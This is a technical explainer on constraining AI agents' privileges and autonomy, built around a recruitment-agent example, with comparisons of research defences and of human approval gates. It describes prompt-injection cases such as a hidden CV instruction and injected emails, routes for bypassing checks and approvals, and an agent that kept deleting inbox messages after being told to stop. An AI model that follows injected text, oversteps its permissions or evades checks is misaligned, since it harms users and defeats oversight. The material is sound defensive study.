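A sandbox does not limit what an agent's credentials allow it to do on outside systems it can reach. For example, an agent in a strict container can still delete a customer database if it can connect to the database and has a token that permits deletion.

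An outbound network allow list restricts where the process can connect. The employer blocks all direct connections and leaves one route through a proxy, a program that forwards traffic. The proxy refuses any request for a host name that isn't on a short list. The allow list must also cover the lookups that turn host names into addresses, because an attacker can hide data in the name the agent looks up.

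The list limits where the agent can send data, but not what it sends. Because most web traffic is encrypted, a simple proxy can read little more than the host name. If the list includes a popular file-sharing site, the agent can upload applicants' details to an attacker's account there. IMDA's case study of the drug company MSD describes a related restriction, under which agents built into purchased software are allowed by default to work only within the vendor's product.

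### Rate and spending limits

A rate limit counts an agent's actions and blocks any above a maximum. It doesn't distinguish good actions from bad ones, but it limits how much can go wrong before somebody notices. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe agents that keep replanning and handing each other unclear tasks until their tool calls exhaust the system. A cap on calls would stop that loop, but it would not prevent a single disastrous payment.

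How the system counts can double the limit. Suppose it allows four invitations a day and resets the count at midnight. An agent can then send four at 23:59 and four more at 00:01. In another common design, the "token bucket" (unrelated to access tokens), the agent starts with b permitted actions and regains them at a rate r. The most it can do in time t is:

b + r × t

With b = 4 and r = 4 per day, the agent could send up to eight invitations in one day. If the limit instead counted the invitations sent in the 24 hours before each request, the agent could send at most four.

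Spending limits work the same way, but they cap spending instead of the number of actions. They restrict the agent only if the service stops when the limit is reached, and some cloud budgets just email a warning unless the customer configures them to do more. Both kinds of limit should also apply to the combined total of a parent agent and its sub-agents. Otherwise, an agent capped at four invitations could create ten sub-agents that each send four.

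### The state of the standards

NIST had not issued a standard for agent identity by November 2026. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a laboratory project that would apply existing standards, including OAuth and SPIFFE, to agents and produce a practical guide. The project would at first cover only agents inside an enterprise. Booth, Fisher and colleagues also asked the public how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict.

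*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the proposal drew more than 600 formal responses. The NCCoE, the part of NIST responsible, has since published a summary of the comments and opened an online collection of resources. Its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for "super intelligence") shows that it was still inviting comments and had not yet drafted a project description. In October, NIST staff continued their series of posts on the subject with Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026).

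On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalised more general guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. The guidelines cover how government agencies and cloud providers should issue, verify and revoke tokens, according to *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026).

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect agents to tools, uses OAuth as its main method of authorisation and follows the draft of OAuth 2.1, according to Booth and colleagues. In the version dated 25 November 2025, which IMDA's framework cites, a tool's server must accept only tokens issued for it and must not pass them on to another service. A calendar tool therefore can't reuse the agent's token at the payroll system. But authorisation is optional in that version, and the rules cover only tools that the agent reaches over the web, while a tool on the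 same machine takes its credentials from the environment it runs in. An employer that buys an "MCP-compatible" tool therefore still has to find out whether the tool checks authorisation.

The protocol also lets a tool's server request more information from the user during a task. NIST warns that such a request could be used to obtain a password, which would let the agent impersonate the user. Under the protocol, servers should not request sensitive information this way.

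The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, finished token exchange in 2020 and both Rich Authorization Requests and DPoP in 2023. Newer proposals address problems that agents make more pressing. WIMSE concerns the identity of programs that work across several systems. The Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant would let a company's login system confirm an employee's identity to other applications. NIST describes both as emerging standards. Transaction Tokens would carry the details of the original request through a chain of services, so that authority shrinks at each step. IETF drafts expire after six months unless someone updates or replaces them, and a product built on one may have to change.

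Members of the OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops login standards, told NIST that people and agents expect more detailed control than organisations have yet put in place. The unfinished work is mostly on long chains of agents and agents that work across companies. An employer can use existing standards to limit a single agent with a fixed task.

### Settings for the recruitment agent

The employer first gives the agent its own database role, here for post number 417:

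```sql
GRANT SELECT ON post_417_applications, post_417_job,
  post_417_shortlist TO recruitment_agent;
GRANT INSERT ON post_417_rankings TO recruitment_agent;
GRANT EXECUTE ON FUNCTION mark_invited(integer)
  TO recruitment_agent;
```

The first grant covers three views, which are saved queries that show only the rows for this post. The second lets the agent add rankings but not change or delete them. The third lets it run a function that changes a candidate's status from "shortlisted" to "invited" and does nothing else.

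Those three grants may not be all the access the role has. PostgreSQL, a widely used database system, lets every role run newly created functions by default. If recruiters add people to the shortlist through a function that runs with its owner's rights, the agent may be able to call it too, even though adding anyone to the shortlist is one of its forbidden actions. The employer has to revoke that default and grant permission to run each function by name.

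The other settings, again with invented figures, might be:

| Control | Setting | What it can't express |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar | Sees when the named interviewers are busy; creates events only on a separate interview calendar | "Create events but never move or delete them" |
| Mail | No mail credential; a small mail service accepts a candidate number and a slot, looks up the address and fills in fixed wording | Whether this candidate should get an interview |
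| Daily cap | Four invitations in any 24 hours, counted by the mail service | Which four |
| Network | Database, calendar, mail service and model provider only | What the agent sends to them |
| Files | Its own program, read-only, and one temporary folder | What the agent does through its tokens |

A mail token that only allowed sending would have kept the agent out of the inbox but still let it write anything to anyone. The mail service prevents a hidden instruction in a CV from changing the address or the wording. With its sending cap, a malfunctioning agent would need more than two days to send the 12 invitations its record allows for the vacancy.

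These settings stop the agent from opening salary records, because its role has no grant on the salary table.

These restrictions don't stop the agent from cancelling another candidate's interview, because the calendar token covers that too. The same token would let the agent get round the mail restriction by adding an outsider as a guest and putting applicants' details in the event description. The employer could put a second small service in front of the calendar that only creates events and checks the guests and description each time.

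## Checking each action before it runs

The small service in front of the recruitment agent's calendar would be a runtime check, software that examines each proposed action and decides whether to carry it out. Unlike a database role, which applies the same permissions to every request, a runtime check can also take into account the values in the request, what the agent has already done, and facts that change during the day. Like any reference monitor, it works only if the agent has no other route to the calendar.

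### The steps of a check

Most runtime checks follow roughly this procedure:

1. **Intercept the call.** The checking software receives the tool's name and the proposed values before any tool runs.
2. **Confirm that the tool is registered.** If the tool is missing from the approved list, the software denies the call.
3. **Compare each value with its limits.** A value must have the right type and fall within its allowed range or list.
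4. **Test preconditions and history.** The software looks up current facts, such as a candidate's status, and earlier actions, such as how many invitations the agent has sent.
5. **Consult the policy engine.** The engine receives the call and the collected facts, applies the written rules and returns an answer.
6. **Allow, deny or escalate.** The software runs the tool, refuses the call, or holds it until a person decides.
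7. **Log the result.** The entry records the call, the facts, the answer and the rule behind it.

If a lookup fails or the policy engine does not respond, the software should deny the call. Engineers call this "failing closed".

Two calls that arrive together can exceed a limit if the software checks each one before counting the other. Suppose the agent may send 12 invitations and has sent 11. Both checks find a count of 11 and pass, so the agent sends a thirteenth invitation. To prevent this, the software has to check the limit and reserve an invitation in a single operation, before the tool runs.

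The answer can also be wrong because the facts behind it are wrong. Zhang and colleagues' *ActGov* computes some facts directly from stored records, such as whether an approval is still outstanding. For others, such as whether a value came from an untrusted source, a language model reads text and chooses from a fixed set of answers. Only the rules decide whether to allow the action, but they can still allow a harmful call if the model misjudges the source.

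### One call that passes and one that fails

The recruitment agent's rule for invitations might look like this:

```text
allow send_invitation(post, candidate, interviewer, slot) when
    post == 417
    and interviewer in interviewers(417)
    and days_until(slot) is between 0 and 30
    and status(candidate, 417) == "shortlisted"
    and free(interviewer, slot)
    and invitations_sent(417) < 12
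otherwise deny
```

Suppose the agent has sent five invitations and proposes a sixth:

```text
send_invitation(post=417, candidate=88,
                interviewer="Lee", slot="15 December, 10:00")
```

The reviewer has shortlisted candidate 88, Lee is one of the named interviewers and is free, and the date is within 30 days. Every condition holds, so the software runs the tool, which sends the invitation and changes the candidate's status to "invited".

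The agent then reads a CV with a hidden instruction and proposes another call:

```text
send_invitation(post=417, candidate=91,
                interviewer="Lee", slot="15 December, 11:00")
```

The tool is registered, the values have the right types and Lee is free at eleven. But candidate 91's status is "applied", so the software denies the call and logs the condition that failed. A list of permitted tools would have allowed both calls.

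The head of recruitment may sometimes prefer a different outcome, such as escalating a thirteenth invitation to a recruiter, who might have a good reason to interview one more person.

### Why a decision made at start-up can be wrong later

Deciding everything an agent may do when it starts can go wrong, because the risk of an action can change while the agent runs. In an example from Microsoft, an agent holds a token for Slack, a workplace chat service, and uses it to post meeting summaries. The same token becomes dangerous once the agent has read a confidential document or the chat includes people from outside the company. A check of the token alone would miss this, because the token has not changed.

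Facts can also change after approval. A list of invitations approved at nine o'clock is out of date if the reviewer takes candidate 88 off the shortlist at noon.

Decisions made at start-up can also be too strict. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reply to an email with a named file. The agent may discover only later that it has to search a cloud drive for the file. In another case, a website sends a one-time code to the user's mailbox and tells the agent to enter it on a confirmation page. The agent has to follow this outside instruction to finish the user's task.

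A good design must therefore let an agent's permissions change during a task without letting an attacker change them. Researchers have mostly tested such designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated banking, travel, chat and office systems. It hides attackers' instructions in the data the agent reads. The attack success rate is the share of attacked cases in which the agent does what the attacker wanted.

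### Progent and rules over tools and arguments

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks each tool call against a set of rules, without using a model. Each rule allows or forbids one tool when its arguments (the values in the call) meet stated conditions, such as "allow `send_slack_msg` when the recipient is alice". The software applies "forbid" rules first and denies any call that no rule allows.

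A model does usually write the rules from the user's request, however, and updates them as results arrive. For each proposed policy P′, a solver checks whether it stays inside the current policy P. With A(P) as the set of calls that P allows, the condition is:

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

If so, the software applies the change automatically. Otherwise the change is an expansion and needs approval.

Shi and colleagues illustrate this with a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first the agent is only allowed to search for that email. The list includes summarising recent emails and posting the summary to the user's Slack, so the agent needs more permissions and someone has to approve them. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. Even if this instruction tricks the model into proposing a rule that allows the forwarding,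 the solver identifies the new rule as an expansion. Only 6% of the updates in the AgentDojo tests were expansions.

The solver can't distinguish a legitimate expansion from a malicious one. Both requests in this example come from emails, so the protection depends on the approver accepting the legitimate request and refusing the malicious one.

With GPT-4o as both the agent and the rule writer, Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. On Agent Security Bench (ASB), which has ten kinds of agent, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. In these tests, every expansion was approved automatically to imitate a careless user. On AgentDojo, the first set of rules alone reduced the rate to 2.5%, and careful human review reduced it to zero.

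These results come from work first published in 2025 with a model that is now old, and one later test was less favourable. In *AGENTCAP*, Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026) reran Progent with GPT-4o and restored two attack tasks that Progent's released version leaves out. About 5% of attacks succeeded. The agent completed 68.0% of tasks when not under attack, roughly 13 percentage points fewer than without Progent. They found that the generated rules often allowed only the values the model had anticipated from the task.

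Much of this loss in task completion seems to depend on which model writes the rules. In the *Ajar* tests by Sharma and colleagues, Progent did not reduce task completion with Claude Sonnet 5 but reduced it by 5.2 points with the smaller Haiku 4.5.

Updating the rules also creates a risk. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile text in a tool's result may cause an update to relax the limits. Shi and colleagues tried three attacks on the update step, again with automatic approval, and attack success rose only slightly.

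When Progent denies a call, it gives the agent the reason and suggests trying another tool or value, which helps the agent finish its task. Millstone and colleagues' enforcement software reports only that the call failed. An attacker can also use an explanation to work out what to change, so the better choice depends on what the explanation would reveal. For example, the message "Candidate 91 is not shortlisted" would reveal little to an agent that can already read the shortlist.

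### ToolFence and authority compiled before the agent reads anything

ToolFence fixes most of an agent's permissions before the agent reads any untrusted text. A separate model receives the user's request and a trusted description of each tool, and writes permissions for this one task. If the user asks the agent to pay $100 to BillPay, the permission amounts to this:

```text
tool:       send_money
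recipient:  BillPay, from the user's request
amount:     100, from the user's request
uses:       1
```

When the user doesn't know a value in advance, such as the recipient's name in a bill, the permission can require it to come from a particular field in a particular tool's output. The agent can choose values that don't affect security, such as a greeting.

Ordinary code checks every call against these permissions. The tool and values must match, the task must have reached the right stage, and the permission must have a use left. If text on a web page persuades the agent to try to pay $100 to "Mallory" instead, the recipient does not match and the code blocks the payment. The code reserves the single use before it sends a payment. It restores that use only if it can verify that the payment did not happen, so an unclear result can't lead to a second payment.

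If the agent needs something the permissions do not cover, another model reviews the request and can add a permission. The agent then has to propose the call again and pass the normal check.

Li and colleagues removed parts of the system to find out what each contributed. With Llama 3.3 70B on ASB, removing the checks on values raised the attack success rate from 5.1% to 24.0%. Without the option to add permissions, the agent completed 35.8% of tasks under attack, compared with 44.3% for the full system and 40.1% for an agent with no defence. An agent whose permissions cannot grow during a task can therefore complete fewer tasks under attack than an undefended one.

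On AgentDojo with the model Qwen3-max, ToolFence reduced the attack success rate from 21.2% to zero, and the share of harmless tasks completed fell from 66.3% to 64.3%. On a sample of 200 cases, the average time per case rose from 6.3 to 10.3 seconds.

It did less well against attacks that take many steps. On AgentLAB, which spreads an attacker's instructions across several records, the attack success rate fell from 76.3% to 29.4%. Li and colleagues explain that such instructions can make a malicious action look like a necessary part of the task, so the reviewing model may approve permissions that are too broad.

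Checking where a value came from also fails if the attacker has already deceived the user. In one AgentDojo task, the user's request gave the attacker's account number as a new landlord's. ToolFence allowed the payments because the number came from the user.

*TraceGrant* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) similarly has a model write a contract from the user's request. Text the agent reads later can fill gaps in the contract but never extend it. After a tool runs, the software also checks that it did what the contract authorised. None of the 949 attacks in AgentDojo or the 400 in ASB succeeded, and the agent completed 77.3% of tasks under attack in AgentDojo and 83.0% in ASB. The guarantee holds only if the fields that supply important values are genuine. If an attacker can edit the field that names a project's owner, the agent may send a report to the wrong person while staying within the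 contract.

### AgentCap and permissions that expire

AgentCap issues a signed token for each approved action, after checking seven conditions:

- The software has not suspended the agent.
- The tool is in the catalogue.
- Protected values, such as a payment's recipient, have an acceptable source.
- The agent's declared purpose is on the list for that action.
- The agent's trust score is high enough.
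- The agent already holds any permissions that must come first.
- The new permission would not complete a forbidden combination, such as reading private records and contacting outsiders.

A separate gateway checks the token before running the tool. In the sample policy for payments, a token lasts 30 seconds and covers one payment. The agent's model declares the purpose, so the declaration isn't evidence of good intent, but it stops the agent from reusing a token for a different purpose.

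An agent can delegate a token to a sub-agent in the same session. The sub-agent's token covers the same action and resource, but it can't last longer or allow more uses than the parent agent's token, and it permits fewer further delegations. The gateway checks every token in the chain back to the original, so cancelling a parent's token also disables all tokens derived from it.

AgentCap can also revoke permissions automatically. Each agent starts with a trust score of 0.8. A denied call or other anomaly multiplies the score by 0.7, so three in a row reduce it to 0.56, 0.39 and 0.27. The agent loses permission to change data after the second and all its permissions after the third.

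This mechanism can punish an honest agent for a badly written rule. The sample payment policy requires a score of at least 0.8, so one mistaken denial would stop a new agent from making payments. Each normal result closes only 1% of the gap between the score and 1. The agent would need *n* normal results, where:

1 − 0.44 × 0.99ⁿ ≥ 0.8

The smallest such *n* is 79. An employer using this design would want a person to be able to reset the score.

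On AgentDojo, attack success fell from 45.6% to 5.1% with GPT-4o and from 33.2% to zero with the newer GPT-5.4. The share of harmless tasks the agents completed also fell, by 3.1 percentage points with GPT-4o and 7.2 with GPT-5.4. On InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 attacks, attack success fell from 23.2% to 8.6% with GPT-4o and from 12.0% to zero with GPT-5.4. Each measured check took less than 0.2 milliseconds because it did not use a model.

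Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao used the benchmark's tool and task descriptions to write a policy for each kind of task, and froze these policies before the tests. This is reasonable for an agent with a known job, but a general assistant would receive requests for which nobody had written a policy. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao have not yet tested AgentCap against attackers who adapt to it. Some of the successful attacks on GPT-4o used values the policy didn't protect or fields it had failed to mark as untrusted, and an adaptive attacker would look for such gaps.

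### CaMeL, FIDES and tracking where data came from

A check on individual calls can miss data that has passed through several steps. The software could use labels that follow the data, like those in *FAVA*, to block any calendar event in which the recruitment agent combines an outside guest with details from an application, even if the agent has reworded them.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, uses one model to write a program from the user's request alone and a second, isolated model to process untrusted text. A special interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and who may read it, and checks this information before each tool runs. Injected text can still corrupt a value, but it can't add a step to the program.

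FIDES, which Costa and colleagues proposed in the same year, tracks two kinds of label through the agent's planning and tool results. Confidentiality labels mark data that must not reach certain people, and integrity labels mark data that may be untrustworthy. Liao and colleagues explain that FIDES applies its rules to these labels before any action with serious consequences. Shi and colleagues point out that someone first has to label the data sources. A wrong label would undermine the later checks.

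A plan written in advance works poorly for some tasks. In the example of Alice's to-do list, the program's author cannot know which steps to include, because the steps are in an email that only the isolated model may read.

In 2026, Li and colleagues reran CaMeL on AgentDojo with Qwen3-max. No attack succeeded, but the agent completed 43.1% of harmless tasks, compared with 66.3% without the defence. Each case averaged 81.7 seconds, nearly 13 times as long, mainly because CaMeL repeatedly calls a model to write code. On AgentLAB, 35.2% of attacks still succeeded.

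The loss of useful work depends on the model here too. Sharma and colleagues measured a loss of 21.6 points with Claude Sonnet 5 and 4.1 points with Haiku 4.5. Neither they, Li and colleagues, nor Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested FIDES, so their results include no comparable figures for it.

### How the designs compare

The table gives results from AgentDojo. The change in completed tasks is in percentage points and covers tasks without an attack.

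| Design | Tested by | Agent's model | Attack success | Tasks completed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | Shi and colleagues, 2025 | GPT-4o | 39.9% → 1.0% | Little change | Not reported |
| Progent | Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026 | GPT-4o | 45.6% → about 5% | −13 | Not reported |
| ToolFence | Li and colleagues, 2026 | Qwen3-max | 21.2% → 0% | −2.0 | 1.63 times as long |
| ToolFence | Li and colleagues, 2026 | Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5% → 0% | −2.3 | Not reported |
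| AgentCap | Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026 | GPT-4o | 45.6% → 5.1% | −3.1 | Under 0.2 ms per check |
| AgentCap | Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 33.2% → 0% | −7.2 | Under 0.2 ms per check |
| CaMeL | Li and colleagues, 2026 | Qwen3-max | 21.2% → 0% | −23.2 | 12.95 times as long |

Comparisons are safest between rows with the same testers and the same model. Li and colleagues averaged six kinds of attack, so their figures are not directly comparable with the others. ToolFence and AgentCap were each tested by their own developers, and none of these studies compared the two directly.

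AgentDojo may also be too easy for some current models. Sharma and colleagues found that one of its standard attacks did not succeed even against their undefended agent. They therefore reported no attack success rate, since a rate of zero with a defence in place would not have shown that the defence worked.

The models can still be vulnerable to prompt injection. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) tested four models with real tools and carefully constructed attacks. On average, 90.6% of attacks succeeded against agents that chose one step at a time, and 79.1% against agents that planned first. The more capable models tended to be more vulnerable because they followed complex instructions better.

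### How much privilege the defences leave open

An attack test reveals only whether a defence stopped the calls that the agent actually proposed. *Ajar* instead asks the defence about thousands of other calls. Each unneeded call has a weight *w*, from 1 for a harmless read of the user's own data to 27 for an irreversible action that affects money or other people. The privilege left open is:

(total *w* of unneeded calls allowed) ÷ (total *w* of all unneeded calls)

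Sharma and colleagues also counted how many of AgentDojo's own attacks each defence would have permitted if the agent had attempted them. A simple list of the tools each task needs would have permitted 99 of the 609 attacks. With Claude Sonnet 5, Progent would have permitted 34 and CaMeL 16.

The task of adjusting a tenant's rent payment shows that these defences can be too permissive or too strict. Progent allowed the agent to set the rent to the correct amount, 1,200, but also to 0, 0.01 or 12,000. CaMeL refused all four amounts, including the correct one.

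The measurements support updating rules during a task, because the updates mostly removed access the task didn't need. When Sharma and colleagues froze Progent's first set of rules, the privilege left open rose from 10.3% to 16.1%, while the number of necessary calls it allowed barely changed.

They also tested a defence already in commercial use, the Auto mode of Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code, in which a model judges each call. It left 30.1% open and reduced task completion by only 3.4 points. Auto mode aims to block actions that are destructive, irreversible or directed outside the user's environment, so many harmless calls count against it under a measure of least privilege. The share left open rises to 53.7% when every call is weighted equally, so Auto mode blocks dangerous calls more often than trivial ones.

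Small differences in these figures mean little. When Sharma and colleagues repeated the tests with identical inputs, each defence gave the same answer on 91% to 98% of calls. Checking a call against finished rules is deterministic, but the model that writes the rules may write different ones each time it runs. The benchmark's own checks confirmed only 27% of the labels that classed a call as needed or unneeded, and the rest came from *Ajar*'s rules.

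### Blocked work and rule maintenance

Defences also refuse calls that a task could legitimately make. Of 1,432 such calls, Progent refused 22.7% and CaMeL 41.5% with Claude Sonnet 5. Some of these calls are optional or can happen at another time, so not every refusal ruins a task. But Progent allowed 16 calls in one valid order of steps and refused them in another, which would be hard for a user to understand.

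Rules written by people can contradict each other, so AgentCap includes a tool that examines a policy before anyone uses it. In a customer service policy, the tool found that no agent could delete a customer record, because one rule required a permission that another rule excluded. Such an error would block legitimate work until someone noticed it.

Rules also become outdated when tools change. If the recruitment software's vendor renames "shortlisted" to "selected", the invitation rule will deny every invitation, and recruiters will quickly complain. It is worse if the vendor adds an optional "copy to" field, because a rule that does not mention the field could let the agent send copies to anyone. ToolFence avoids this by denying any call with a value that its permission does not list. Each new tool adds more details to maintain, and Zhang and colleagues consider handwritten policies increasingly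 difficult to keep up as the number of tools grows. *ActGov* has a model propose new rules from tool descriptions and past failures, but an administrator still has to confirm them.

### Calls that bypass the check

Progent can run as a proxy between an existing agent and its external tools. The proxy is easy to install, but it can't check calls to tools built into the agent. Developers can cover those tools by adding Progent to the agent's own code.

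Open-ended shell access defeats a runtime check much as it defeats a list of tools. Each command the agent asks to run is checked, but a rule that allows commands beginning with `python` allows almost anything Python can do. That includes sending an invitation directly, if the program can find the recruitment software's token on the machine.

Keeping the credential out of the agent's reach is better than lengthening the list of forbidden commands, because an agent can write the same program in many ways. Millstone and colleagues store the credential behind the checking software, which itself makes the request to the target system. The employer can then give the shell no useful credentials and block its network connections, so the agent has to use the checked tool to send an invitation.

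Even a complete check can leak some information. In one of Millstone and colleagues' trials, the software correctly hid protected records, but the agent inferred something about the hidden records from the number that remained. Checks on tool calls also don't cover what an agent writes in its answer, so injected text can still corrupt a summary.

### OWASP's standard and Microsoft's specification

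Each agent framework has its own way to add checks, so a company that uses several may have to write the same rule several times. Two projects with nearly identical names, both abbreviated to ACS, try to solve this problem.

OWASP announced its Agent Control Standard on 2 September 2026. According to the *OWASP GenAI Security Project's Agent Control Standard (ACS)* page, the standard defines how agent platforms provide "hooks", the points where outside software can apply a policy. *TechIntelPro's Agent Control Standard Launches Open Framework for AI Governance* describes hooks for receiving input, calling a tool, storing a memory, running code and starting a sub-agent. At each hook, a policy can allow, deny or modify the action.

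*Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents*, from Pillar Security, a contributor to version 0.1.0 of the standard, adds that the component deciding on an action can also ask about it or defer it. The standard calls this component a "Guardian Agent". If an organisation uses a language model for this role, the check will have the weaknesses of any model-based filter.

OWASP's standard covers the check and also sets formats for listing an agent's components and for recording each decision so that existing security tools can read the logs.

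The Agent Control Specification is part of Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit. A company writes one file that sets which policies apply at which of eight points: start-up, user input, before and after each model call, before and after each tool call, final output and shutdown. The same file can work with agents written in different programming languages. In Microsoft's example, the file sets a rule against emailing outsiders to apply just before a tool runs.

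Microsoft's software returns "allow", "warn", "deny" or "escalate", and the program that runs the agent must carry out that decision. *Microsoft's Agent Control Specification* states that errors lead to denial and that identical inputs produce identical decisions. However, those inputs can include a language model's assessment, which may vary between runs.

The software also retains no information from one check to the next, so the program running the agent has to supply the full context each time, including earlier tool calls and the sensitivity of the data involved. In the Slack example, if that program does not report that the agent has read a confidential document, a rule against posting afterwards will not apply.

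## Enforcing human approval as a limit on autonomy

Two recruitment agents might have the same tools, tokens and database role, but one sends an invitation as soon as its checks pass, while the other has less autonomy because it waits for a recruiter to approve the invitation. The scope record therefore states autonomy separately from permissions, and the employer needs a separate control to enforce it.

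### Levels of autonomy and least agency

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, defines autonomy as how far developers design an agent to act without its user. It treats autonomy as a design choice separate from the agent's abilities. For example, an agent whose only tool is a calculator can run all day unsupervised. The essay describes five levels of autonomy, each named after the user's role.

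| Level | User's role | How the work is divided |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and decides; the agent helps on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and work, and the user can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and works, and asks the user for preferences and direction |
| 4 | Approver | The agent turns to the user only when it is stuck, needs a credential or reaches a consequential action |
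| 5 | Observer | The user can read the logs and switch the agent off, but cannot steer it |

An agent's autonomy level is a weak guide to risk by itself. According to the essay, a level 4 agent may be about as risky as a level 5 agent if a single click from the user lets it take the same actions.

In December 2025, the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2025) released a separate top ten for agentic applications, which includes tool misuse and the abuse of identity and privilege. OWASP's principle of least agency extends least privilege by saying that an organisation should give an agent no more autonomy than its task needs. The principle addresses the part of excessive agency that narrower permissions can't fix.

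### What makes an approval rule enforced

Instructing an agent to ask first states a limit but does not enforce it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) cites the case of a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and continued after she told it to stop.

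To enforce the rule, an organisation needs an approval gate, software that holds an action until a person approves it. The gate should meet four conditions:

- **The agent does not decide when it applies.** The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners leave that decision to the system's designers or operators.
- **The action cannot run without approval.** The agent must have no other route to the tool. IMDA advises denying the action by default if the approver is unreachable or the approval system fails.
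- **The approval covers one exact action.** Approval to invite one candidate must not work for another.
- **The approval expires.** Otherwise the agent could use it after the circumstances have changed.

Suppose the recruitment agent has sent its 12 invitations, and the employer has set the runtime check to escalate a thirteenth to a recruiter. The gate might then work like this:

1. It stores the proposed call and shows the recruiter the candidate, interviewer and time. It takes these from the call itself, because the agent's own description could be wrong.
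2. When the recruiter approves, it computes a hash of the call, a short value that changes if any part of the call changes.
3. Just before execution, it computes the hash again, compares the two, and checks that the approval is unused and has not expired.
4. It repeats the other checks, such as whether the slot is still free, and then runs the call.

The saved approval might contain:

```text
call:      send_invitation(post=417, candidate=104,
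                           interviewer="Lee",
                           slot="18 December, 14:00")
hash:      7f3a...
approver:  recruiter-12
expires:   30 minutes after approval
uses:      1
```

If the gate recorded only "invitation approved", the agent could read a hidden instruction while it waited and replace candidate 104 with someone else. The wrong person would then receive an invitation logged as approved by a recruiter. *Approval Laundering* (2026) examines this problem in programming agents. The action that reaches the tool may differ from the approved one, even if everyone agrees the approval was correct. A better reviewer can't prevent this, because the change happens after the review.

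A command's effect can also change while its text stays the same. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) observes that a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. If the agent can edit the script after approval, a hash of the command alone will still match. Either the hash has to cover the script too, or the agent has to lose write access to the script.

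Exact approvals create more prompts, so products often let people reuse approvals. In Tencent's programming agent CodeBuddy, one of IMDA's case studies, approval to edit files lasts for a session, but approval of a shell command is permanent for that project or command. A monitor can require fresh approval if a later command looks suspicious, such as one that downloads the usual documentation page but also writes an unexpected file. This is a sensible compromise for routine work, but the monitor may miss a change, whereas a hash detects every change.

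### How carefully people review requests

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts in Claude Code. The figure had reached 97% by August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands were probably safe, and a careful reviewer would have approved them too, so these rates don't prove that users were careless.

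To test how people respond to dangerous requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The decline fits approval fatigue, in which people stop reading requests closely after seeing many of them. The testers were not working on their own projects, and people protecting their own files might check requests more carefully. But low stakes don't easily explain the decline, because the stakes were equally low at the start of the session.

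People who aren't programmers also approve actions they never asked for. Yan had 113 of them supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned task. Participants who had to decide on every action approved 40.3% of the unrequested ones. Nearly nine in ten let the assistant phone the airport, and about a third let it read private messages. Some may have decided they wanted the extra help, as users are entitled to do, but their approvals still show that an approval prompt doesn't reliably keep an agent to its original task.

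Many users avoid approval prompts. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105. Users had turned on automatic approval in 80 of these, and the prompt did not make the command's effect clear in 31, with some reports involving both.

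Software that learns from past approvals could make this worse. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because a user who approves out of fatigue leaves the same record as one who is satisfied. They also recommend letting people reject a whole approach, so that an agent doesn't respond to a refusal by trying a slightly different command.

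### Fewer and better-chosen approvals

If reviewers have limited attention, asking them to approve more actions can make an agent less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that sends a reviewer five actions a day with one that sends five hundred, and concludes that the second can have the worse outcome. This conclusion comes from a model of fatigue, not an experiment with people, but it is consistent with the decline among Anthropic's testers.

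But reducing the number of prompts is not enough. Some of Yan's participants set rules in advance for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information, with a choice of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They then saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions they saw. Overall, they blocked about 20 percentage points fewer of these actions than people who reviewed everything. Yan recruited some of this group later, without random assignment, and the study can't establish why they approved more. They may have felt that setting rules had already protected them.

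An organisation therefore has to choose which decisions a person should review. IMDA suggests high-stakes, irreversible and unusual actions, plus any that the user wants to control. For the riskiest actions, it suggests that the approver give a written reason. People may also be better at judging a plan than a single command. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual requests, although many of the rejected plans were probably unsuitable rather than dangerous.

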